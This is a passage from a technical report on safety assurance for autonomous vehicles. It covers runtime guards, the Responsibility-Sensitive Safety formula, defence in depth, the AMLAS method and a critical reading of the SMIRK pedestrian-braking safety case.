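Designers can sometimes make the guard's job easier by changing the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated learned perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own isolated track. The operator gives up some routes, but the bus becomes much easier to assure.

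### How a guard takes over

A delivery drone might have to stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A high-performance channel, perhaps a large neural network, flies the drone and picks its route. A monitor reads the drone's position and speed from an ordinary navigation unit and calculates its distance from the boundary. A switching rule determines when control passes from the network to a fallback, in this case a conventional autopilot that brakes and holds position.

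The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the drone is flying towards the boundary at 15 metres per second, and the autopilot needs one second to take over and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The drone covers 15 metres before braking and another 37.5 metres while braking. If the navigation unit may be wrong by 5 metres, the rule must trigger the switch at least 57.5 metres from the boundary. Switching much earlier would interrupt flights that were in no danger.

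The drone will now stay in its airspace whatever mistakes the network makes, as long as the navigation unit, the rule, the autopilot and the override mechanism work. None of these uses AI, so engineers can assure them by established methods. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "assuredly guarded", and they note that F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach.

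A real guard has to check more than a boundary. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, that provide for separate guards on the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with recovery actions. They also list "defeaters", reasons why the argument for the guards might not hold, which the maker has to answer.

A guard can introduce hazards as well as remove them. It adds complexity, and it may override people or systems that were doing the right thing, as happened in the 737 Max crashes.

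### Failures that defeat both parts

Suppose a learned driving channel does something dangerous once in 10⁴ hours, and its guard misses one such failure in 10³. If the two fail independently, their rates multiply:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is one uncaught failure in ten million hours, although neither part is anywhere near that reliable by itself.

Now suppose that the channel and the guard share a camera, and that 5 per cent of the channel's dangerous failures happen because low sun has blinded it. The guard can't catch any of these, so the rate becomes

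0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

When the AI and its guard share a camera, the system fails about once in 200,000 hours, 50 times as often as it would if their failures were independent. A camera fault that defeats both is a common-cause failure. A better guard would barely help, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the camera. If the guard missed only one failure in 10,000, the system's failure rate would fall to 10⁻⁸ per hour with independent failures, but would still be about 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the shared camera.

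To get the rate down to 2 × 10⁻⁷ with the original guard, the maker would have to reduce shared failures from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Showing this from experience would require the maker to observe about 3,000 dangerous failures of the channel, with none also defeating the guard because of a shared cause. At one failure per 10⁴ hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving. The maker could stage failures on a test track instead, but only those its engineers had thought of.

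Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to multiply two failure rates of 10⁻⁴ and claim a combined rate of 10⁻⁸. They see no feasible way to validate that the failures are independent at that level, and no strong reason to expect it, because some scenes are hard for any perception system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged them several yards. Test sets are unlikely to include such a scene.

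Diversity still helps, even if nobody can say exactly how much. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend using it to reduce the trust needed in any single learned component. They advise engineers not to assume that components fail independently and to estimate from experimental data, where possible, how often failures coincide.

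The probability of perfection that Rueß and Burton mention is also well suited to a very simple guard. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that if this probability is high enough, assessors can make very strong claims for the whole system. This approach addresses programming mistakes, but a guard with a faultless program still won't work if its only camera is facing the sun.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

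A guard for a car has to allow for what other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, propose rules for this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They concede that no car can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

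Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses the legal duty of care as common-sense rules, such as not hitting someone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is poor. It then defines these rules mathematically. The rules do not depend on how a car's software reaches its decisions, so conventional software can guard deliberation by checking a neural network's plan against them.

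For a car following another in the same lane, the rule against hitting someone from behind gives a minimum distance:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car may take before it starts to brake, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car will then brake at b_r or harder, and b_f is the hardest braking that it has to expect from the front car.

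The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which the rear car can also use.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, its own braking is 4 and the front car's is 8. The minimum distance is then

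10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below this, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than 2 during the first half second and must then brake at 4 or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay where it is.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. The car starts in a safe situation. Whenever the situation becomes dangerous, the formula leaves just enough room for the proper response, which ends with either a safe gap or the car at a standstill. The same argument applies to every later dangerous situation. The guard can also work out the acceleration limit that each nearby car imposes and apply the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in the formal verification of RSS,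 includes safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars heading towards each other.

The proof holds only if the values in the formula are right. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it. A guard that allowed for unlimited braking would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 65.4 metres away, which is too far for normal traffic. If rain cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the required distance rises to 58.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about other people.

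### The guard has to perceive too

The guard applies the formula to the context model, so a perception error can lead to a crash even when the guard works as designed. Suppose the real gap is 35 metres but perception reports 42. Since 42 is more than the required 40.4, the check passes and the car drives on. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s². Even if the guard responds at that instant, the rear car may need 65.4 metres to stop, and it has only 60, made up of the 35-metre gap and the 25 metres that the front car covers while stopping. In that case, it hits the stationary car at about 24 km/h.

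An error in speed can do the same. If perception measures the front car's speed as 22 metres per second when it is 20, the calculated minimum gap falls to 35.1 metres, and a correctly measured gap of 36 metres passes. If perception misses the front car, the guard has no gap to check.

The main objection to the dependability perspective is that a guard can rely on the same context model as the system it checks. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, the guard can't protect that pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection themselves when they criticise RSS and similar proposals.

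Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem. They say at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect each object, which would also make each subsystem easier to validate. They want a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If two independent subsystems were to both miss an object at that rate, each could fail about once in 30,000 hours. But if just 1 per cent of one subsystem's misses also affected the other, the joint rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 300 times the target.

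A context model can be unusable even when several sensors are working. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the car classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it never established where she was going. A guard that used this context model would have had no reliable prediction of her path to use in its checks.

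### Simple guards with their own sensors

A guard can avoid the shared context model if it has a simple one of its own. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, can combine a radar measurement of the distance to whatever is ahead with a few equations for how the car slows down. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for such a guard if its job is narrow, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. They call such a narrow set of conditions a micro-ODD, where ODD stands for "operational design domain", engineers' usual name for the operating domain.

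This approach gives only crude protection. Emergency braking can react to a false alarm, brake harshly when slowing gently would have been enough, or cause the car to be hit from behind. It also does not address many dangers. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association, in which existing systems had some effect against rear-end collisions and none against side-on collisions at junctions.

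A simple guard may create danger by overriding a system that has more information. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) imagine a car that moves over to give a cyclist room. A lane-keeping guard with no information about the cyclist detects the car leaving its lane and steers it back towards the bicycle.

To avoid this, the guard needs a context model nearly as rich as the main system's, and Jha and colleagues explain why that is hard to achieve. If conventional software could build one, the main system could use that software too. If the guard uses machine learning, it has the problem it was supposed to solve. A second learned perception system would also be expensive and would probably receive less development and testing than the first.

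Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a similar trade-off for guards on AI models that talk to people. A guard can enforce many limits weakly or a few strongly. They borrow an idea from robotics, an external layer that checks each action, but do not claim that it gives an absolute guarantee, partly because the layer has to estimate the state of the interaction and may get it wrong.

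### Defence in depth

For the near term, Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining crude guards with sophisticated ones, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the reactor efficiently. If conditions start to drift, a limitation system brings them back into a safe range while the reactor keeps running. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system needs full assurance, but emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rare.

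In a car, the main driving system corresponds to the control system and emergency braking to the shutdown system. A safety system between them also uses AI, but with a different and perhaps simpler context model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Emergency braking would treat the box as an unknown obstacle and stop the car abruptly. The safety system would also detect an unknown obstacle, but early enough for the car to change lanes.

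The safety system needs much weaker evidence than the emergency brake because the claim made about it is more modest. Suppose the brake would operate once every 100 hours without the safety system, and the safety system resolves nine in ten of these situations before the brake is needed. The brake then operates once every 1,000 hours, which passengers might accept. A team could test the nine-in-ten claim with a few hundred realistic encounters.

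Bloomfield and Rushby's most elaborate design has several emergency guards, each for its own micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking might suit city traffic, while cameras that look further ahead, combined with speed control, might be better on a highway. A detector chooses the guard that fits the conditions. The detector must also be assured, and Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure it can work without AI, although they expect its task to be fairly simple. The layers must also be compatible. For example, if emergency braking is too sensitive, the main system must avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it.

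### Making the context model the focus of assurance

A more ambitious reply is to assure the context model itself, which Jha and colleagues call "model-centred assurance". They reason that conventional software can check whether a plan is safe given a correct context model, so the remaining task is to make sure the model is correct. It can be inexact as long as it is "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the world. In the following-distance example, where the front car is really at 35 metres, a model that puts it at 33 metres satisfies this condition, but one that puts it at 42 does not.

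Most perception systems build a list of objects from sensor data. Jha and colleagues object that very different scenes can produce the same image, and that such a system may let one fleeting image outweigh everything it has already learned about the scene. They propose reversing this process with a method called predictive processing. The context model predicts the sensor data, and the system compares the prediction with the actual data. If the difference is small, the system corrects the model slightly. A large difference counts as a "surprise", and a slower process looks for the cause, which may be a sensor error or a real change such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

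Suppose the context model has placed the car in front 35 metres away for several seconds, and a single camera image now places it at 42. A car can't move 7 metres further away in a tenth of a second, so the system can give the image little weight and check the radar. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a vehicle the system has been tracking suddenly vanishes. The slower process might work out that something undetected, such as a white truck against pale clouds, has come between the two vehicles. It can then add the truck to the context model, tell the sensors where to look for it and have the car change lanes as a precaution.

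Predictive processing should therefore reduce sudden errors, including the loss of history in the Uber crash, but it is much weaker against steady ones. If a badly calibrated camera makes every distance a fifth too long, it will put the front car at 42 metres in every image when the real gap is 35. The context model will also predict 42 metres, so there will be no surprise, and the RSS check will pass when it should fail. A radar could expose the error, but only if it did not share it, so the argument again depends on independence.

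*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) extends the idea to image classification. According to the paper, an assurance case for Jha and colleagues' design would have to show that the system is protected against systematic errors that cause no surprise and that it responds safely when a surprise occurs. The paper also identifies other useful warnings, such as an image being ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data.

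Nobody in this line of work has yet shown that a context model built this way is accurate enough for a driverless car. Jha and colleagues described their paper as purely conceptual, with no mathematics and a case study still in progress. In his talk *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, Rushby (2021) called his focus "theory/speculation about assurance for autonomous systems". In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby still held that nobody could guarantee the accuracy of a model built by learned perception, and they left assured perception as a longer-term challenge.

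In their revised report of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely less on predictive processing and claim only modest confidence in it. They use it to reduce how often the emergency guard has to act, and rest the safety claim on the guard. This division is reasonable where the guard covers the hazard, as it may for a stopped car on a highway. At a junction, where emergency braking did nothing in the American tests, the maker would need either a better guard or direct evidence about the learned perception.

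## Assuring the learned perception component itself

A simple guard can't handle the pedestrian crossing by itself. Its radar may detect something upright and still at the kerb, but that could be a person or a lamp post. The car couldn't get down the street if it braked for every such object, but if it waited until one moved into its lane, it might brake too late, since it needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road. To slow down early enough, the car has to recognise that the object is a person, and engineers know of no dependable way to do that on an open street without machine learning.

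The strongest argument for assuring learned perception directly is that some of the car's safety still depends on the neural network, however many safeguards surround it. An assurance case with no evidence about the network leaves that part of the risk unexamined.

People who favour guards can accept this. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote templates for Dstl that provide for several kinds of guard, and they also wrote a separate one for a learned sensor. That template bases confidence in the sensor on real and simulated trials and on how the developers built it. The disagreement is over how much of the safety argument such evidence can support.

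*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for producing evidence that a learned component is safe. The method has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Developers work through them while building the component, and return to an earlier stage if a later one exposes a problem. Each stage produces evidence and ends with a section of written argument. Together the sections form a safety case for the component, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole system.

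### Turning a hazard into a requirement on a detector

Scoping starts from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. Suppose this analysis shows that the car could hit someone on a crossing if perception misses them. The engineers decide how much the learned component must do to prevent this. They can require less of it if another sensor or a human driver provides a backup. Scoping produces a requirement in everyday terms, independent of any particular technology. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the object detector must identify people on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away.

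The second stage translates the requirement into measurements, because nobody can test a network against "correct positions" until the phrase is defined. In the same example, the box that the detector draws around a person may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains them. The detector must place the person within 5 pixels of their true position in the image, and must identify whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements extend these performance requirements to different conditions, such as a stated range of lighting and any pose. The team then checks that the list still expresses the original requirement, either by expert review or by simulating a car whose detector meets the listed requirements.

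A safety requirement can easily lose part of its meaning when it is translated into a requirement on the perception component. Suppose the camera's images are 752 pixels wide and cover an angle of 45 degrees. At 50 metres, an error of 5 pixels sideways is about 28 centimetres, which hardly matters. But suppose the car also estimates distance from how far below the horizon a person's feet appear. If the camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road, an error of 5 pixels up or down puts a person 50 metres away at about 65 or 41 metres. A tolerance of 5 pixels is therefore adequate for a car that measures distance by radar but dangerous for one that relies on its camera.

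Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a component and what its written requirements specify. They doubt that anyone can write a complete set of concrete requirements for an open environment. They also warn that an overall score can hide how much more dangerous some errors are than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much worse than misreading it as 30 mph, but each counts as one error.

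AMLAS takes the amount of risk that society will accept as an input and does not set numerical requirements itself. The figure of 0.93 is only an illustration. If the hazard analysis is wrong, a team can complete all six stages and produce a sound argument for the wrong requirement.

### What the other four stages produce

In the data stage, the team writes and justifies requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images for a car come from a camera mounted at the right height, on the kinds of road where the car will drive. Completeness is harder to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues consider a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. If the team checks these systematically, it might find that it has no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph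 sign in light rain in the early morning. It must then collect such pictures or explain why it can do without them.

The team collects separate data sets for developing the network, for the developers' own tests and for final verification, and logs how it obtained each one. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic situations in which the network might fail, and they keep this data from the developers. Otherwise the developers could fix the particular failures in the set without fixing the general weakness behind them.

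The learning stage produces the network, a log of the reasons for the choices made during training, and the results of the developers' tests. Several candidate networks may meet the requirements, each better with a different type of object, and the team has to justify the one it chooses.

Verification produces results for every requirement and a log showing that the verifiers worked independently. The verifiers can test the network on the hidden data or prove properties of it mathematically. A correct proof can still be of little use. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, which reveals little about how the network performs in rain.

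In the last stage, deployment, the team predicts the errors the network will make, records them in a log of erroneous behaviour, and shows that the rest of the car can tolerate them. It also tests the whole car in a set of driving scenarios and has the car monitor the assumptions behind the safety case. If one assumption is daylight, for example, the car must measure the light and hand over to a driver when it gets too dark.

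The rest of the car can correct some of the network's errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that is right in 80 per cent of images, and a car that acts on the majority result from several successive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. But errors in successive images are seldom independent. If an umbrella hides the woman's head and shoulders in one image, it probably hides them in the next four, so taking the majority result barely improves accuracy.

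### SMIRK, a published safety case

A method like this is hard to judge without a complete example, and carmakers seldom publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish research and industry partners built it over two years. They believe theirs is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its creators, and they released the software, data and argument for others to examine.

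SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. SMIRK does not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call "ghost braking". They judged this potentially fatal as well, and the driver can't counteract it.

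When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The autoencoder compresses that part and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction differs greatly from the original. A few written rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground, provide a last check before the car brakes as hard as it can.

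The team set six numerical requirements for images in which the radar has found such an object. Four concern missed pedestrians and false detections, and the table below lists them with the results. The other two require the system to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their true position and to process at least ten images a second.

Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent accuracy figure from the example in AMLAS and checked in trials that it was good enough for SMIRK. They based their limits for misses and false detections on earlier research. They did not derive any of these numbers from how many injuries it would allow, although a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that on real roads the radar picks out one harmless object an hour, which stays on a collision course for four seconds and so produces 40 images. If one false detection is enough to start braking, the permitted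 rate of 0.1 per cent per image would cause ghost braking about every 25 hours, which few drivers would accept.

### The test results

The simulator had only eight human figures, which the team divided among the three data sets. The training set contained three adults. The verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids, which should not trigger braking. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the verification tests on 208,884 images.

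A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half the total area they covered together.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with unfamiliarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
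| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest error in position was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in the driving tests took about a twentieth of a second to process. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The table supports this conclusion only in part. The detector alone made twice as many false detections as the limit allowed, even though the team had tuned it to meet the limit on the development data. The unfamiliarity check solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected many people, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. The fourth requirement is that 99 per cent of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, but the test required only 97 per cent. With the check on, SMIRK achieved 97.7 per cent, so it passed the test but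 failed the requirement as written.

Nearly all the additional misses involved the construction worker, and road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road. Over the whole verification set, the check raised the number of missed images from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker and from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman. Combining the published breakdowns by distance and by figure gives a miss rate for the construction worker of about 8 per cent within 50 metres. This is above the 7 per cent limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. His work clothes may have looked unlike anything in the training images. The check is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, but it cannot distinguish them from unfamiliar people.

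SMIRK could make this worse because once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK continues to ignore it whatever later images contain. If the check rejects the first clear image of a road worker, SMIRK will not brake for the worker at all, which a per-image miss rate does not show.

In the final tests, the team drove the simulated car through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, then repeated them with small random changes. The team chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, and it never braked for a shape. This is encouraging, but even if the 25 scenarios and their 25 variations were a random sample, we could conclude only that SMIRK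 fails in fewer than about 6 per cent of cases.

The 208,884 verification images are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials, which could have demonstrated a failure rate below one in 69,000 if none had produced an error. The images of pedestrians came from 1,848 short scenes with only three people in the same weather, so a detector that works on them may not work for other people.

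Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. A simulator contains only what programmers put in it, so the network got very little training in telling people from other things. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and every shape had the same simplified one. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. SMIRK also missed about 22 per cent of people who were partly in view at the edge of the image, which is where a person stepping out in front of a car first appears. Some of the team had earlier found that similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in another simulator.

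Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish evidence that a claim is false from reasons to doubt the support for it. The results for the construction worker are evidence against the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance. The claim about false detections remains open, because the simulator lacked variety and the tests contained few things that a network might mistake for a person.

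SMIRK is still good evidence for AMLAS as a method. An outsider can find these weaknesses because AMLAS required the team to write down its requirements, keep its data sets separate and report results for each group. SMIRK is much weaker evidence that a safety argument can rely heavily on learned perception, because the tests established miss rates of a few per cent per image even on an empty country road.

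### Estimating reliability in use

SMIRK's results describe its test images, but a car's owner needs to know how often the detector will fail on the road. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to estimate this failure rate for a classification network, as the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi). The pmi is one candidate for the quantity that the German guide calls λ_AI.

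The calculation extends the weighted average of miss rates in dry weather and rain to many more conditions. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and adds up the errors expected in each:

pmi = sum over all cells of (probability that an input falls in the cell) × (share of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong).

The first factor comes from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people a car encounters are in clear view, 9 per cent are partly behind a parked car and 1 per cent are under an umbrella. The network gets 0.5 per cent of the first group wrong, 5 per cent of the second and 40 per cent of the third. The pmi is then 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.3 per cent. People under umbrellas are rare, but they account for almost a third of the errors.

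Umbrellas also account for much of the uncertainty. If the 40 per cent comes from 8 errors in 20 test images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent. Umbrellas could therefore contribute as little as 0.2 percentage points to the pmi or as much as 0.6. An assessor who wants a better estimate should collect more pictures of umbrellas before collecting more of people in clear view.

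Dong and colleagues estimate the second factor, the share of errors in a cell, by testing the network on small variations of known inputs. If a cell contains one photograph and the network classifies it correctly, ordinary testing records no errors there. But if testers generate 1,000 slightly altered versions and the network gets 100 of them wrong, the estimated error rate for the cell is 10 per cent. Many other researchers ask only whether any small change can fool a network. Dong and colleagues consider the proportion more useful, because almost every network can be fooled by some small change and every practical application tolerates some risk.

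This approach assumes that the altered versions have the same correct answer as the original, which is reasonable if pictures of different things are always far enough apart. But a distant child may occupy only a few pixels, so a small change to the image could remove the child. The approach also assumes that the profile matches real use, so Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring the main quantities after release and updating the argument.

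Assessors also can't directly divide up the space of possible images because it is too large. A SMIRK image has 360,960 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 100,000 digits. Assessors have to work with a simplified description of each image instead, and the network may respond very differently to two images with similar descriptions.

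Dong and colleagues tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and studied a healthcare application. The vehicle studies show that engineers can extend an assurance argument from a whole vehicle down to a network. A city street would be a harder test because it contains many more kinds of object and nobody knows how often each occurs.

Their framework also includes a step that SMIRK lacked, in which engineers derive the component's target from the risk to the whole vehicle. They first decide on an acceptable risk, such as one no greater than that of human drivers. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to work out how reliable each part has to be. Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure to respond per million encounters with pedestrians, and a separate emergency brake catches nine in ten of the detector's misses. The detector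 may then miss one pedestrian in 100,000. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss, provided they resembled real use. A large fleet could record that many, but the calculation also requires the emergency brake to work just as well in the cases that are hardest for the detector.

### Whether detection scores predict danger to the vehicle

Even a reliable estimate of a detector's error rate may poorly predict how often the car will hurt someone. In SMIRK, for example, scores were sometimes bad when there was no danger and good when there was.

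With the unfamiliarity check on, 533 false detections remained across all distances, and 507 of them were of children more than 80 metres from the car. The network had found each child but drawn a box that did not fit well enough. If the child had been in the car's path, braking would have been correct. In another case, the predicted box covered much of a pedestrian but scored only 0.3, apparently because a single stray pixel had made the ground-truth box far too large. These detections count as errors under the score, but they pose no danger of ghost braking.

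In 2 of the 25 driving scenarios with a pedestrian, the car hit the person even though the detector had recognised them in the first possible image. In one, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed down when it hit them. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the collision. Better detection would not have prevented either collision, because the person was already too close when the radar triggered the detector.

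The timing of errors also matters. Two detectors running at ten images a second might each miss a person in 10 per cent of images. If one misses every tenth image, a car at 50 km/h never loses more than about 1.4 metres of warning. If the other misses 20 images in a row and then works perfectly for 18 seconds, the car travels 28 metres during the gap. In the wet-road example, the detector should find the woman at 40 metres and the car needs 31 metres to stop. That leaves a margin of 9 metres, so only the first detector is safe, even though both have the same score. SMIRK's requirement on runs of five images sensibly addresses this problem, and it is unfortunate that the team relaxed it.

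Borg and colleagues, citing research by Fitash Ul Haq and others, say that testing a network by itself can't detect many safety violations, and they want more tests of complete systems. SMIRK can't show how strong the link between scores and danger is, because it has only one detector, which succeeded in every scenario. A better experiment would run many detectors with different scores through the same scenarios and compare how many collisions each one has.

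Engineers could also weight each mistake in the score by its effect on the car's plan. They would run the planner once with the true scene and once with the detector's version, then measure the difference between the two plans. Missing the woman at the kerb would count heavily because the car would no longer slow down, while missing a man on a bench behind a fence would count for almost nothing. However, a flawed planner can make the score misleading. A planner that wrongly uses the dry-road braking figure does not brake until the crossing is 21 metres away. If the detector misses the woman at 30 metres, the plan does not change and the mistake scores zero, although a correct planner would already have been braking.

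The detector could also report how uncertain it is, so that the car can be more careful. Bloomfield and colleagues include conformal prediction among the methods for measuring confidence. This method gives a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or signpost", instead of a single one. The developers can choose how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 95 per cent of the time, and the method achieves this if the new images are like the ones they used to calibrate it. The car can then slow down whenever "pedestrian" is in the set. Unfamiliar scenes remain a problem because they are least like the calibration images.

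The benefit also depends on how the car responds to a warning. SMIRK's autoencoder gives a crude measure of uncertainty, but SMIRK doesn't brake for unfamiliar objects because its designers feared ghost braking. A better option, for a car that could slow down gently, would be to drive more cautiously when it detected the construction worker's unfamiliar clothes.

### Networks that change or come from elsewhere

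AMLAS is mainly for networks that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues think other kinds of machine learning may benefit from parts of it, particularly the guidance on requirements and data. If the network is updated, the team has to repeat the deployment stage.

This arrangement works well if the carmaker controls the whole process, as the SMIRK team largely did. The team used a published design for its detector but trained it from scratch on its own images. But a carmaker that starts from another company's pre-trained vision model may not know what data the model was trained on, so it can't complete the data log for that part of the training or be sure that its verification images are new to the network.

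Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, address a similar problem for generative AI and AI agents, where a supplier may change a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't freeze the version it assessed. They propose safety cases that developers update as new test results arrive, and arguments based on comparison, for example that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. Carmakers could use such an argument to show that a new version of a detector is as good as the old one on the tests they ran, but the old version would still need its own safety case.

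Lee and colleagues' templates supplement the York method but do not replace its requirements for a detector. Those requirements assume a detector whose boxes and labels an engineer can compare with the truth, and a vision-language-action model may have no such output. The requirements also mostly concern the component's output, and Chance and colleagues note that safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues do allow a team to require that people can interpret a network's decisions if this affects safety, but SMIRK's networks produce no explanations. A detector that recognised pedestrians mainly by their feet could pass every test in the table as long as their feet were in view.

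## Examining how the system decides

A manufacturer may test a self-driving car at a few hundred pedestrian crossings, but customers will use it at thousands of others. The test results are useful only if the car handles the new crossings as it handled the tested ones, which depends on how its software detects pedestrians and decides what to do. For example, a detector that relies on seeing people's feet may miss pedestrians behind low walls.

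Sifakis therefore wants evaluators to examine cognitive properties as well as behavioural ones. The behavioural properties are safety, security and usefulness, which includes speed and efficiency. He thinks these cover everything essential about traditional systems, but not about systems that imitate human decision-making. For those he adds normative properties, which concern whether a system's decisions comply with the legal or moral rules it holds, and intent-directed properties, which concern how it chooses its goals and plans how to reach them.

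A car may drive through a red light for different reasons. Its perception system may have classified the light as green, it may have had no rule about red lights, or its planner may have weighed the rule against a delay and gone ahead. Only in the last case did the car have the rule, detect that it applied, and break it.

### Knowingly breaking a rule

Sifakis expresses some cognitive properties in agent logics, which add terms such as "knows" and "permits" to ordinary logic. An agent is dishonest if it asserts a statement and knows that the statement is false. If a chatbot asserts that the Earth is flat, nobody can tell from the assertion alone whether it is lying or ignorant. An agent acts irresponsibly if it does something and knows that its norms prohibit it:

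does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N)).

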